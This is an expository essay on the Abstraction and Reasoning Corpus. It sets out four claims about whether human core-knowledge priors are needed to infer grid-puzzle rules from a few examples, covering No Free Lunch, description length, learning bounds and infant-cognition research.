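# Human core-knowledge priors and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus: are they needed to infer a task from a few examples?

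## ARC, core knowledge and the four claims made about them

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of 1,000 small visual puzzles that measure how well a person or machine can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle shows the solver about three pairs of coloured grids. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Most people can do this without practice, but as late as early 2024 the best programs solved only about a third of the hidden puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025).

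Chollet attributes people's ability to learn easily to the assumptions they bring about objects, goals, numbers and shapes, which developmental psychologists call core knowledge. He argued that a general AI system should contain these assumptions too, and that a machine that shared them with us would be easy to teach by example. At the end of 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model passed the nominal human baseline on the original ARC puzzles. Since then, researchers have been able to ask whether actual successful solvers, and not just hypothetical ones, needed the human assumptions.

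### What an ARC task looks like

A grid is a rectangle of cells. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30, with a median size of about 9×10. Each cell holds one of ten symbols, which people usually view as colours and programs read as integers. A demonstration pair is an input grid and its correct output grid. A task has 3.3 demonstration pairs on average, and most tasks have a single test input. The solver must choose the test output's height, width and the colour of every cell, and a single wrong cell counts as failure. Chollet allowed three attempts per test input; the current rules allow two.

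ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the ARC competitions, includes a task with only 2×2 grids in its *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*. The guide leaves the choice of colours open, so this description uses blue, yellow, pink and green on a black background. In the first demonstration pair, the input has one blue cell at the top left, and the output is entirely blue. The other two inputs each have one coloured cell at the bottom left, yellow in the second pair and pink in the third, and each output is entirely that colour. The test input has one green cell at the bottom right, and the correct output is entirely green.

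The intended rule, the one the task's author had in mind, is to fill the grid with whichever colour is not black. In all three demonstrations, the coloured cell happens to be in the left column, so a solver could instead infer that the grid should be filled with any colour found in that column. This rule reproduces every demonstration but fails on the test input, where the left column is black and the rule gives a black grid. People overlook it, presumably because they see a coloured thing on a background and do not expect its position to matter.

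Most tasks are bigger than this. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the easy ones as an illustration. Its grids are 9×9, and every red cell gets yellow neighbours at its corners, while every blue cell gets orange neighbours along its sides.

Chollet divided the 1,000 tasks into 400 for training and 600 for evaluation. He published 400 of the evaluation tasks and held back 200, so that nobody could write a program with the answers already in it. The organisers have since split those 200 into a private half, for programs that run offline in the competitions, and a "semi-private" half, for commercial models that run on their owners' servers. Every task has its own rule, and people made most of the tasks by hand, because someone could reverse-engineer a program that generated them. Chollet's first evidence that people could do the tasks was slim, coming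 from three people with high IQs who worked separately. At least one of them solved each task. He later renamed the series ARC-AGI to avoid confusion with other benchmarks, and the 2019 collection is now ARC-AGI-1.

### Why the test comes with a list of assumptions

Chollet objected to judging AI by its skill at a chosen task, usually a game. When IBM's program Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its builders had learned how to make a chess program and very little else. He argued that developers can produce skill at a known task either by writing the solution into the program or by supplying enough training data. To show that skill gained from data proves little, he described a lookup table that stores a suitable action for each of many situations and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, the table would play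 any video game well but still have almost no ability to handle anything new. He thought the AI of the day was not far from this. OpenAI Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its priors and experience into skill at tasks it did not know in advance. A prior here is an assumption, made before seeing the examples, that leads a learner to favour some rules over others. He also wrote the definition as a formula, with priors and experience added together in the denominator. On this definition, a test score means little unless we know what the test-taker started with.

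Experience is easier to control than prior knowledge, because a test can use new tasks and give only a few demonstrations of each. A tester can't remove what people already know, so Chollet used only tasks that call for a short list of priors every person already has, and he published the list. He pointed out that IQ tests also assume a good deal about what people know, but their makers never write it down. ARC tasks contain no words, arrows, pictures of cats or anything resembling chess. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives the example of a test in written English, which would handicap any machine without extensive training on text and any person who does not know English.

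Chollet leaves reflexes off his list of human priors because they are too specific to the human body, and built-in learning strategies because they are what he wants to measure. For the remaining priors, which are knowledge about the world, he turned to core knowledge theory. The theory, due mainly to the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, holds that human thinking grows out of a few early systems for representing different parts of the world. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, quotes a 2007 summary by Spelke and Katherine Kinzler that lists four systems, for objects, actions, number and space, and possibly a fifth for social partners. Favole and colleagues note that later work has brought the number to six.

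Chollet called core knowledge theory a credible foundation, but said that the exact nature of innate human knowledge was still an open problem and listed among ARC's weaknesses that it might not capture that knowledge correctly. His description of the theory has also shifted somewhat. In 2019 he wrote of innate priors, but in *ARC Prize 2025*, the report on last year's competition, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say that children acquire this knowledge very early, "typically before age four". The difference matters because four years is a great deal of experience, and if a child can learn an assumption in that time, a machine might learn it as well.

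### The four ARC priors

The longest entry on Chollet's list is objectness, which he divides into cohesion, persistence and contact. Cohesion is the expectation that some cells belong together because they touch or share a colour. Persistence is the expectation that an object still exists when something obscures it. In one task, the solver has to recover objects from a noisy grid. Contact covers how objects meet. For example, a red shape slides towards a blue one and stops when they touch, or a diagonal line grows across the grid and rebounds from a red obstacle.

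Objectness can't be stated as a single fact, because what counts as an object varies from task to task. Favole and colleagues, whose solver must first turn grids into objects, show two readings of the same picture. Two green patches that meet at a corner are two objects if only cells that share a side count as connected, but one object if corners count as well. The solver has to discover from each task which reading it requires. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, call the core knowledge that ARC requires "enormously open-ended" and give the difficulty of recognising an object in its context as their example.

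Goal-directedness is the only one of the four priors that concerns minds, so it matters whether ARC requires it. ARC tasks consist of still pictures, but people can often read an input and its output as the beginning and end of a purposeful process, as in a task where a line travels across the grid, turns when it hits an obstacle and reaches a target by an efficient route. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) gives the example of drawing the shortest path through a maze. Chollet writes that this prior "may not be strictly necessary to solve ARC", though it is likely to be useful. A solver could, for instance, treat "shortest path" as a geometrical description, without any notion that somebody wants to get somewhere. Moskvichev and colleagues read Chollet as assuming only the other three priors. Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction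 and Reasoning Corpus*, keep all four and say that goal-directedness requires "anthropomorphizing objects into agents".

The numbers and counting prior covers comparing quantities, sorting objects by size, repeating a pattern a fixed number of times, and simple addition and subtraction. In a typical task, the solver sees several kinds of object and must identify the kind that appears most often. All quantities are below about ten.

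The last group is basic geometry and topology: lines and rectangles, symmetry, rotation, enlarging and shrinking, and the difference between being inside and outside a perimeter. In one task, the solver completes a shape so that it is symmetrical about a marker. *Infusing Lattice Symmetry Priors in Attention Mechanisms for Sample-Efficient Abstract Geometric Reasoning* (Atzeni, Sachan and Loukas, 2023) uses another task as its example. Yellow patches hide parts of a pattern, and the solver has to fill them in so that the whole pattern looks the same after a quarter turn.

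Both successors to ARC keep the assumption. ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in 2025, has the same format with harder tasks, and Chollet and colleagues write that all of them "require only elementary Core Knowledge". ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games without instructions. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) drops counting from the list of permitted priors and limits the designers to objectness, geometry and topology, basic physics and the recognition of agents.

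### Four claims

The 2019 paper contains at least four separate claims about priors. They are easy to confuse, but they differ a good deal in strength, and someone can consistently accept one and reject the next.

The weakest claim, the bias claim, is that no learner can infer a rule from a few examples without some prior. Chollet takes it from the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result about learning and search averaged over all possible problems. He summarizes the theorem's message, without hedging, as "to learn from data, one must make assumptions about it". In the 2×2 task above, for example, only an assumption from outside the demonstrations can separate the intended rule from the left-column rule. The bias claim does not specify which assumptions a learner should make, and although human ones would work, others might too.

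The match claim, which fills that gap, is that for tasks like ARC's the learner's prior must be close to the human one. Chollet's wording is more careful than the way people have used it. He writes that a system without innate human knowledge "would be at a critical disadvantage compared to humans" in turning a given amount of experience into skill at a human task. This is a claim about efficiency. It implies that such a system will need more examples or more training than a person, but doesn't rule out that the system eventually acquires the skill. His way of measuring intelligence also doesn't require the two parties being compared to have the same priors. He recommends similar priors as a practical matter, because nobody knows how to fully measure a system's prior knowledge.

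The published list of priors is meant to be sufficient for ARC, so a solver equipped with them should not need to know anything else about the world. Joffe and Eliasmith make the same claim when they write that a thorough understanding of "only these four concepts" can solve ARC-AGI. Even if this is true, it does not show that the four concepts are necessary, because a solver without them might solve ARC another way.

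Atzeni and colleagues make the stronger claim, arguing that solving ARC takes a kind of generalisation that "can only be achieved by proper accounting for core knowledge priors". To support this, they built LATFORMER, a neural network with a modified attention mechanism (the part of a transformer network that decides which parts of the input to combine). The modification makes it easier for the network to learn shifts, rotations and reflections of a grid. On artificial geometry problems, LATFORMER needed about a hundred times fewer training examples than standard attention and transformers did. This is good evidence that systems without such priors have a disadvantage of the kind Chollet described, but it is not evidence that the priors are necessary. Atzeni and colleagues accept that an ordinary transformer can in principle learn these transformations, given enough data.

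Joffe and Eliasmith instead argue from the poor results of large language models on ARC, which they take to suggest that the models' core knowledge is deficient. But they also name weak systematic reasoning as a possible cause, and a low score alone is not enough to distinguish between the two.

The build-in claim is that developers should write the human prior into the system by hand rather than have the system learn it. Chollet writes that general AI systems "should hard-code as fundamental priors these core knowledge principles", and his sketch of an ARC solver does this. A developer first designs a small programming language whose basic operations express the core knowledge priors. The solver then searches for programs in that language that turn each demonstration input into its output, ranks them by simplicity or likelihood, and runs the top three on the test input. Chollet considered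 the design of such a language critical to progress in general AI.

This engineering advice does not follow from the match claim, because a system could have learned its human-like assumptions. Chollet's own texts allow for that. In 2019 he mentioned that the training tasks could familiarise an algorithm with core knowledge, and Chollet and colleagues list this as one of the training set's two purposes in their 2026 report. If 400 puzzles can teach a system the priors, hard-coding them can hardly be necessary, though it may be convenient or efficient.

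The instruction claim is the most ambitious of the four and has the least support. Chollet forecasts that a human-level ARC solver would let people program an AI for a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations, and that the solver "would readily understand human demonstrations" and behave as people expect. If he is right, this matters well beyond puzzles, because anyone building an AI system without a model of people (any representation of how they think or what they want) still needs a way to tell it what to do, and demonstrations are an obvious candidate.

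Chollet calls these forecasts "highly speculative" and says they may prove entirely wrong, as did the 1970s hope that work on chess would explain human thought. His evidence is that people's scores on intelligence tests predict how well they do at other cognitive tasks. This evidence is about people, and it bears on how many tasks a solver could handle, not on whether the solver would interpret a demonstration as its author intended. His only reason to expect that it would is that the solver and its human users would share the same priors. The instruction claim therefore depends on a stronger version of the match claim than "critical disadvantage" supports. If a machine reached human scores on ARC using quite different assumptions, this reason would not apply to it.

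## Why three examples do not fix a rule without prior assumptions

The bias claim, that a learner needs some prior, is the easiest of the four claims about priors to prove. For small grids, the proof requires only counting.

### Counting the rules

Suppose every grid is 3×3 and every cell is either black or blue. There are then 2^9 = 512 possible grids. A rule assigns one of these 512 grids as the output for each of the 512 possible inputs, so there are 512^512 possible rules, a number with 1,388 digits. Most of them are lookup tables without any pattern, which nobody would ordinarily call rules, but a learner that assumes nothing has no grounds for excluding them.

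A demonstration pair fixes the output for one input and leaves the outputs for all other inputs free. Three pairs therefore leave 512^509 of the 512^512 possible rules, or about one in 134 million. Of the remaining rules, exactly 512^508 turn a fourth input into an all-black grid, 512^508 turn it into an all-blue grid, and the same number produce each of the other 510 grids, so every answer has equal support. More demonstrations don't help, because even after 511 of them the output for the last input could be any of the 512 grids.

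In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that machine learning needs bias. By his definition, which Gordon and desJardins quote, a bias is anything other than "strict consistency with the instances" that leads a learner to prefer one generalisation to another. The term does not imply error or unfairness. Here, 512 answers are consistent with the demonstrations, so a learner needs a bias to choose among them.

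### The No Free Lunch theorem and its average

The No Free Lunch theorem, on which Chollet relies, extends this count to learning in general. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the versions for supervised learning, where a learner sees labelled examples and has to label new ones. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with someone who guesses each morning, for three days, whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible sequences of good and bad oatmeal, and 128 methods of guessing from the days before. Every method makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight sequences, someone who expects the past to continue therefore does no better than someone who expects it to reverse.

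By the theorem, if all possible ways of assigning yes-or-no labels are equally probable, every learner has an expected error of one half on cases it has not seen. Similarly, for the 3×3 grids, every learner has a 1 in 512 chance of getting a new grid right with one guess.

The theorem depends heavily on that proviso. Written out in full, a rule for these grids is a table of 512 × 9 = 4,608 bits. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses a counting argument that relies on there being far fewer short programs than long tables. By that argument, fewer than one rule in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than its table. A uniform distribution therefore gives almost all its weight to rules with no description much shorter than a full list of cases. Adopting it means assuming that examples reveal nothing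 about new cases, so all learners do equally badly on them. Chollet grants that the tasks that matter in our universe do not follow such a distribution.

Wolpert replied that anyone who believes the real distribution suits their algorithm has to show it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert's uniform distribution needs a justification just as much, and that he has not given one. This seems right, but a learner without assumptions still has a problem, because they also give a weaker result that needs no averaging. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation where it does badly and some other algorithm does well. In ARC, whatever output grid a learner chooses after three demonstrations, some rule fits all three and gives a different output, which another learner would have guessed.

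Restricting the world to patterns that a computer could generate doesn't solve this problem. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) presents an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a computer can generate a sequence that the program will never learn to predict. At each step, the computer runs the program and adds a bit to which the program gave a probability of at most one half.

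The proof of the bias claim shows only that every learner needs assumptions that suit the problems it will face. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learner's performance as an inner product, which in effect measures how well the learner's assumptions match the actual distribution of problems. The formula does not refer to humans. People wrote ARC's tasks, which is a reason to expect human assumptions to suit ARC, but not to expect them to suit problems from another source.

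### Preferring short rules

A preference for simple rules is the best-known candidate for a prior that would suit almost any source. Ray Solomonoff gave it a mathematical form in 1964. In a simplified version, one writes every rule as a program and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n), so each additional bit halves the weight. One then discards the rules that contradict the data and predicts the next observation from the rest, counting each in proportion to its weight.

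The minimum description length principle defines the best theory as the one that minimises the length of the theory plus the length of the data when encoded using that theory (Li and Vitányi, 1997). For an ARC task, this would be the length of the rule plus the length of a list of corrections for every cell the rule gets wrong. This penalises both a lookup table, which needs no corrections but is very long, and an overly crude rule, which is short but needs a long list of corrections.

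Goldblum and colleagues argue that a general preference for simplicity can work in very different fields. They rearranged tables of data, such as online advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks generalised well enough for the researchers to prove guarantees about their error. They also found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave higher probability to number sequences generated by short formulas, and that untrained language models with random weights had a similar preference.

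This is a fair argument against inferring from No Free Lunch that every field needs its own specialized learner. The argument is weaker for a learner with three examples, because the experiments used far larger datasets. The results on number sequences also measure simplicity in small languages that the researchers wrote for the purpose, and the choice of language matters a great deal when there is little data.

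### One task in two languages

A task on 3×3 grids could have one blue cell in each input, always in the left or middle column. In the three demonstrations, the blue cell is in the middle column of the input, in a different row each time, and in the right column of the same row in the output. In the test input, the blue cell is in the left column.

Two rules fit the examples. The edge rule moves the blue cell right to the edge, which puts it in the right column of the test output. The step rule moves it one column to the right, which puts it in the middle column.

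Suppose one learner writes its rules in an object language and another in a cell language. Each language has eight instructions, so naming one takes 3 bits. Marking where a program ends takes the same number of bits for every program, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The object language has an instruction that slides an object right until something blocks it, and others that place and remove a temporary obstacle. The cell language has an instruction that shifts the whole grid one column to the right, and others for making loops. The remaining instructions don't make any of the programs shorter. The shortest programs are as follows.

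| | Edge rule | Step rule |
|---|---|---|
| Object language | Slide the object right: 3 bits | Place an obstacle two columns to the right if there is room, slide, remove the obstacle: 9 bits |
| Cell language | Start a loop, shift the grid, go back unless the right column contains blue: 9 bits | Shift the grid: 3 bits |

A difference of 6 bits is a factor of 2^6 = 64 in weight, so the learner with the object language favours the edge rule by 64 to 1, and the learner with the cell language favours the step rule by the same ratio. They give different answers even though both have seen the same demonstrations and both prefer the shortest rule. A fourth demonstration with the blue cell in the left column would end the disagreement, because only one of the two rules would fit it, whichever language the learner uses.

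The 2×2 task in the ARC Prize guide has the same structure. The rule "whichever colour is not black" is short in a language that separates things from their background, but "the colour in the left column" might well be shorter in a language that describes grids column by column.

### The invariance theorem

The standard answer from defenders of description length is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. It states that for any two universal programming languages there is a constant c such that the shortest descriptions of any object differ by at most c bits. This is because any universal language can run programs from any other, given an interpreter. For example, a machine that accepts only LISP can run a Python program if a Python interpreter written in LISP is placed in front of it. The shortest LISP description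 of an object can therefore exceed the shortest Python description by at most the length of that interpreter, and a similar limit holds in the other direction. Chollet appeals to the theorem when he writes that his measure of complexity is "machine-independent to a constant".

The constant does not depend on the object, so it becomes negligible as the data grow. Sterkenburg makes this precise with a bound for a predictor that mixes many others. The mixture's total loss on any sequence exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most −log w, where w is that predictor's initial weight. The loss on each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. If a rule has an initial weight of 1/8, the learner's total loss exceeds the rule's by at most 3 bits, and if the weight is 1/512, by at most 9 bits. Nine bits are negligible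 over a million predictions, but over three predictions they are enough for the learner to have given the correct outcome a probability of only 1/8 every time.

The constant can also be much bigger than 9 bits. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected estimates from reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Each output in the 3×3 example holds at most 9 bits, so three demonstrations supply at most 27. A typical full-size ARC output, with 90 cells in ten colours, holds up to about 300. But larger grids don't solve the problem in the two-language example. If two rules both reproduce every demonstration, the demonstrations give no evidence for one over the other, whatever the grid size, and the choice between them depends only on the language.

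*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which defends Solomonoff's approach, concedes that for a short sequence and any continuation, some universal language leads to a prediction of that continuation. One cannot simply require a natural language because, as the treatise also acknowledges, it is hard to agree on a formal definition of "natural". The treatise proposes placing the learner's prior knowledge before the new data, as the beginning of the same sequence. This makes the sequence long, so the choice of language hardly matters.

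### How many examples would be enough

Learning theory puts a number on the exchange between assumptions and examples. The idea goes back to *Occam's razor* (1987), and the simplest version has a short proof. Call a rule bad if it gets more than a fraction ε of inputs wrong. A bad rule reproduces a randomly drawn example with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). At most 2^b rules have a length of b bits, so the probability that any bad one among them survives all m examples is at most 2^b × e^(−εm). To keep this probability at or below δ, it is enough to have

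m ≥ (1/ε)(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

A learner that finds a 10-bit rule consistent with about 100 random examples can be 95% confident that the rule is right on at least 90% of inputs. For a 40-bit rule, it needs about 308 examples. At this error rate, each bit that the learner's language adds to the length of the intended rule requires about seven more examples.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, because the proof allows for the worst case, in which no two bad rules survive the same set of examples. Real learners often need far fewer. The proof also assumes random examples, whereas ARC task designers can choose helpful ones. With three random examples, the formula gives no useful guarantee, since testing even a single candidate rule (b = 0) to this standard takes 30 examples. The bound therefore can't explain how people infer a rule from three.

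The proof also does not require the rules to be simple, because it uses only the number of rules. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* makes this point about results of this kind, while accepting that having a short description is a reasonable, if language-dependent, definition of simplicity. One could pick 1,024 complicated rules at random before seeing any data, number them in 10 bits each, and the figure of 100 examples would still hold. But the intended rule would almost certainly not be on the list. A short list helps a learner only if somebody drew it up with the right kind of problem in mind.

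### Chollet's measure of priors

Chollet uses description length to measure how much a system knows about a task before training. His formula is

(H(Sol) − H(Sol|IS)) / H(Sol).

H(Sol) is the length of the shortest program that solves the task to the required standard. H(Sol|IS) is the length of the shortest program that produces this solution when it can use the contents of the untrained system, which don't count toward its length. The formula gives the fraction of the solution that the system already contains. If a solution takes 40 bits from scratch and 10 bits with the system's help, the system's priors cover three quarters of it. In the Occam bound, the same reduction would lower the sufficient number of examples from 308 to 100.

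Only relevant knowledge counts, so an encyclopedia of chess openings would add almost nothing to a system's score on a grid puzzle. But the formula counts relevant knowledge the system contains even if the system cannot use it, since Chollet does not require the system to be able to produce the solution. There is also no general procedure for computing the lengths. Solutions to grid puzzles are short, so the constant that is negligible for long objects may be a large part of H(Sol). In the two-language example, the edge rule takes 3 or 9 bits depending on the language.

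Chollet also doubts that the simplest program that fits the demonstrations would generalise well. In his example, a learner has to label points on a line and knows that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest programs that fits is "true if x is greater than 0", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A program that stores the known points and copies the label of the nearest one would have succeeded, but it is longer. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes extra bits, and that the shortest program for past data leaves out any information that was not needed to fit that data.

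The example does not show that simplicity fails in general. The short program puts its boundary at 0 largely because 0 is short to write in the language used. The nearest-point program is longer mainly because it has to store the known points, whereas an ARC solver still has access to the demonstrations when it gets the test input. His general worry still stands, because the test may require something that the demonstrations do not. For ARC he suggests choosing among candidate programs with a criterion trained on the solutions to earlier tasks. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, have since tested the simplicity principle directly with CompressARC, a small network that minimises the description length of each puzzle.

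### From some prior to a matching one

A learner with several hundred random examples can use a language in which the intended rule is awkward to express, because the examples will eliminate most of the rival rules. With three examples, many rivals survive, so the learner gets the test right only if it already gives more weight to the intended answer than to any other answer the surviving rules produce. The match claim, that the prior must be close to the human one, rests on this scarcity of examples, not on No Free Lunch. People decide which rule an ARC task intends, so a solver with three demonstrations has to rank the surviving answers roughly as a person would.

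This is a weaker match than having the same concepts. Of the rules that fit three demonstrations on the 3×3 grids, 512^508 give the correct answer to the test input, and a learner that chooses any of them passes. In the two-language example, a learner with no notion of an object could still choose the edge rule if its language had a short way to write loops.

The mathematics also does not specify where the prior comes from. A learner given only three demonstrations of one task may have met thousands of tasks before. If many of them involved things moving to an edge, a learner with the cell language could define its 9-bit loop as a new instruction and then use it for about as many bits as any other instruction. Learning from those earlier tasks would also require a prior, by the same argument, but a poor choice of language does far less harm when there is so much data. This is the treatise's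 remedy of putting prior knowledge in front of the new data. Chollet's formula would give the resulting system the same score whether the new instruction came from evolution, a programmer or earlier training.

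## What psychology shows about the priors ARC assumes

If an ARC solver has to rank answers roughly as a person would, its designers need to know what people assume. Chollet bases his list of priors on core knowledge, the early cognitive systems that Spelke and her colleagues inferred from experiments on infants. Those experiments fit the idea that objects persist and affect each other by touching, but they do not fit exact counting, and few of them concern the symmetries and rotations common in ARC's grids.

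### From four systems to six

In *Core knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) proposed that the mind has a few separate systems, rather than a single general-purpose learner or hundreds or thousands of special devices. Each system has its own principles and its own "signature limits", characteristic failures that let researchers recognise the same system in infants, adults and other animals. Chollet's four priors closely follow their four systems.

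Spelke's book *What Babies Know* (2022) describes six systems, which *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) lists as places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. The single geometry system of 2007 has become two, one for the places people move through and one for the forms that help people recognise kinds of things, such as trees. ARC's geometry is about shapes on a flat grid, so the system for forms seems more relevant. Spelke calls it the least studied of the six and leaves it out of her summary.

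She also holds that core systems work automatically and unconsciously and keep the same limits throughout life. By contrast, people reason deliberately about ARC tasks and can often state the rule they found. Core knowledge could at most supply some of the concepts they reason with.

### Moving objects and still pictures

Most of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things. Researchers show an infant the same event until the infant loses interest, and then show a different one. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* explains that looking for longer again suggests the infant noticed the difference. Researchers infer what infants expect by comparing how long infants look at each of two outcomes.

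In 1983, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a straight rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. They then removed the block and alternately showed the infants a complete rod and two short rods separated by a gap. If the original rod had moved from side to side behind the block, the infants treated the complete rod as the familiar one and looked longer at the two pieces. If it had stayed still, they looked equally long at both. Similar experiments with triangles, spheres and cubes gave the same result. Infants who rode in a moving chair still saw a connected rod when it moved along with them, so the effect depended on the rod's movement through the room rather than across the infant's field of view.

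ARC grids are still pictures. Chollet's cohesion prior groups cells that touch or share a colour, and some tasks require the solver to complete a pattern behind a patch. The four-month-olds failed to see a partly hidden object as whole when the display was still. Adults interpret such pictures easily, but the experiments give no reason to think they do so using the object system they had as infants.

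Colour and shape also matter less in how infants pick out objects than in how ARC defines them. Fei Xu and Susan Carey (1996) showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe, one at a time, emerging from opposite sides of a screen. When the screen was removed, the infants were no more surprised to find one object than two, although other measures showed that they had noticed the difference between the duck and the shoe. In a related experiment with two screens separated by a visible gap, infants did expect two objects, since a single object could not have crossed the gap unseen.

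Not everyone accepts that infants ignore features when they track objects. *Why Not Just Features?* discusses an account in which infants have two systems. One counts objects by category, place and motion, while the other can also use features such as size and colour. If a small blue ball and a larger red ball emerge in turn from behind a screen, the first system registers one object and the second registers two. On this account, the second system is closer to the way ARC defines objects by colour, but it competes with the first, which ignores colour.

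Persistence and contact fit ARC better. According to Spelke, young infants represent objects as solid, as moving along continuous paths, and as continuing to exist when completely out of view. Spelke and Kinzler add the principle that objects do not interact at a distance. An ARC task in which a red shape slides until it touches a blue one follows these principles, but many other tasks break them. Chollet's list includes copying and repeating objects, though physical objects do not copy or repeat themselves, and in the 2×2 task from the ARC Prize guide one coloured cell spreads over the whole grid. Chollet also counts removing noise from a picture as a case of persistence, but the object experiments in Spelke's summary involve screens and obstacles, and nothing like scattered random cells.

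### Efficient agents

The evidence that infants attribute goals to others is strong, but its connection to ARC is loose. Shari Liu and colleagues (2019) showed three-month-olds a person reaching over a barrier to touch an object, which lit up on contact. After the infants lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier. The infants then looked longer if the hand still took the roundabout path, which suggests that they had expected it to go straight to the object. The effect disappeared when the object lit up without being touched, so the infants seem to have needed evidence that the person was causing something. The design comes from György Gergely and Gergely Csibra's work in the 1990s. In another experiment, ten-month-olds watched an agent make more effort to reach one target than another, and then expected it to choose the one it had worked harder to reach.

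These expectations are general at first. Amanda Woodward found in 1998 that infants expect a person to reach for a particular object rather than a particular place. Later work found no such expectation at three months, though infants that age can already learn what someone is reaching for if they get suitable evidence.

A line that turns at an obstacle and takes an efficient route across an ARC grid resembles what the infants saw. But the grid shows no movement or cause, and Spelke and Kinzler report that infants do not interpret the motions of inanimate objects as goal-directed. An adult who sees the line as trying to get somewhere is applying the idea of an agent well beyond the conditions in which infants do. This agrees with Chollet's remark that ARC may not strictly need the prior.

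### Counting is not core knowledge

The largest mismatch concerns number. Infants' object system tracks individual things, so it gives exact numbers, but only up to about three. A separate number system estimates the size of larger sets, and its accuracy in comparing two sets depends on the ratio between their sizes.

Newborns who hear sequences of syllables look longer at pictures with a matching number of objects when the numbers compared are 4 and 12, but not when they are 4 and 8. By six months, infants can tell apart sets in a ratio of two to one, such as 8 and 16 dots (Xu and Spelke, 2000). Infants can also do rough arithmetic. McCrink and Wynn (2004) hid ten objects behind a screen and moved five of them back into view. Infants looked longer when the screen rose to reveal ten objects than when it revealed five.

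The approximate number system becomes more precise with age but never exact. Spelke and Kinzler put the smallest ratio that adults can distinguish without counting at between 1.15 and 1.3, depending on the task. At 1.15, an adult could tell 6 from 7 (a ratio of 1.17) but not 8 from 9 (1.13). ARC uses quantities up to about ten, and an answer with one wrong cell fails. The approximate system might be enough to find the most common shape on a grid with six of one kind and three of another, but not to repeat a pattern exactly eight times.

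Core number also has trouble with counting things of a particular kind. Daniel Hyde and Spelke recorded the brain activity of adults looking at groups of dots. With 1 to 3 dots, the response grew with the number of dots but did not react specifically when the number changed. With 8 to 24 dots, the response reacted to changes in number but did not grow with the number of dots. Infants showed the same pattern. Spelke concludes that people attend either to individual objects or to the set, not to both at once, and that core number therefore cannot represent something like "three shoes". Many ARC tasks require the solver to do this, by counting the objects of each colour or shape.

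Chollet described the core number system as "natural numbers and elementary arithmetic" and included addition and subtraction among the ARC priors because he took them to be part of that system. Infants do add and subtract, but only approximately. Spelke distinguishes core number from the integers because core number does not support exact enumeration. *Core Knowledge and Cognitive Development* (Spelke, 2008) argues more broadly that mathematics is only about 2,500 years old, so people must do it with abilities that evolved for something else.

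Studies of people without counting words suggest that exact concepts of larger numbers depend on counting. The Mundurukú, an Amazonian people, have little formal schooling and no words for exact numbers beyond three. They compare large sets as accurately as educated French adults and can add them approximately, but Pierre Pica and colleagues found in 2004 that they failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five. The Pirahã, another Amazonian people, whose language reportedly has no number words beyond two, can keep track of small sets of objects up to the usual limit. Spelke also cites studies of deaf adults who never learned a conventional language and communicate in gestures they invented. Their grasp of exact numbers is limited too, although they live among people who count, which makes it less likely that some other cultural difference explains the results.

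This makes it hard to defend the claim by Chollet and colleagues, in the 2026 competition report, that "elementary integer arithmetic" is part of the core knowledge all humans share. Most children in numerate societies learn to count at around four, close to the age the report gives, but they learn it from other people. ARC-AGI-3 no longer includes counting, the prior that least qualifies as core knowledge.

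### Rooms and shapes

In the best-known experiments on core geometry, Linda Hermer and Spelke let 18-month-old toddlers see where a toy was hidden in a rectangular room, then turned them round with their eyes closed until they lost their bearings. The toddlers used the distances and directions of the walls to search for it. They ignored a brightly coloured wall and distinctive decorations in the corners, although they used such landmarks when they had not lost their bearings. Rats behave in much the same way. Sang Ah Lee and colleagues later found that children could find their way in a square room when patterns on the walls made it look slightly rectangular.

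In ARC, by contrast, a grid cell has only a colour and a position, so a system that ignores colour would be of limited use. Spelke and Kinzler also note that the system represents large surfaces around the viewer and often fails with the arrangement of movable objects. For example, children could not get their bearings from the layout of a group of objects. An ARC grid is much more like a group of small objects than a room.

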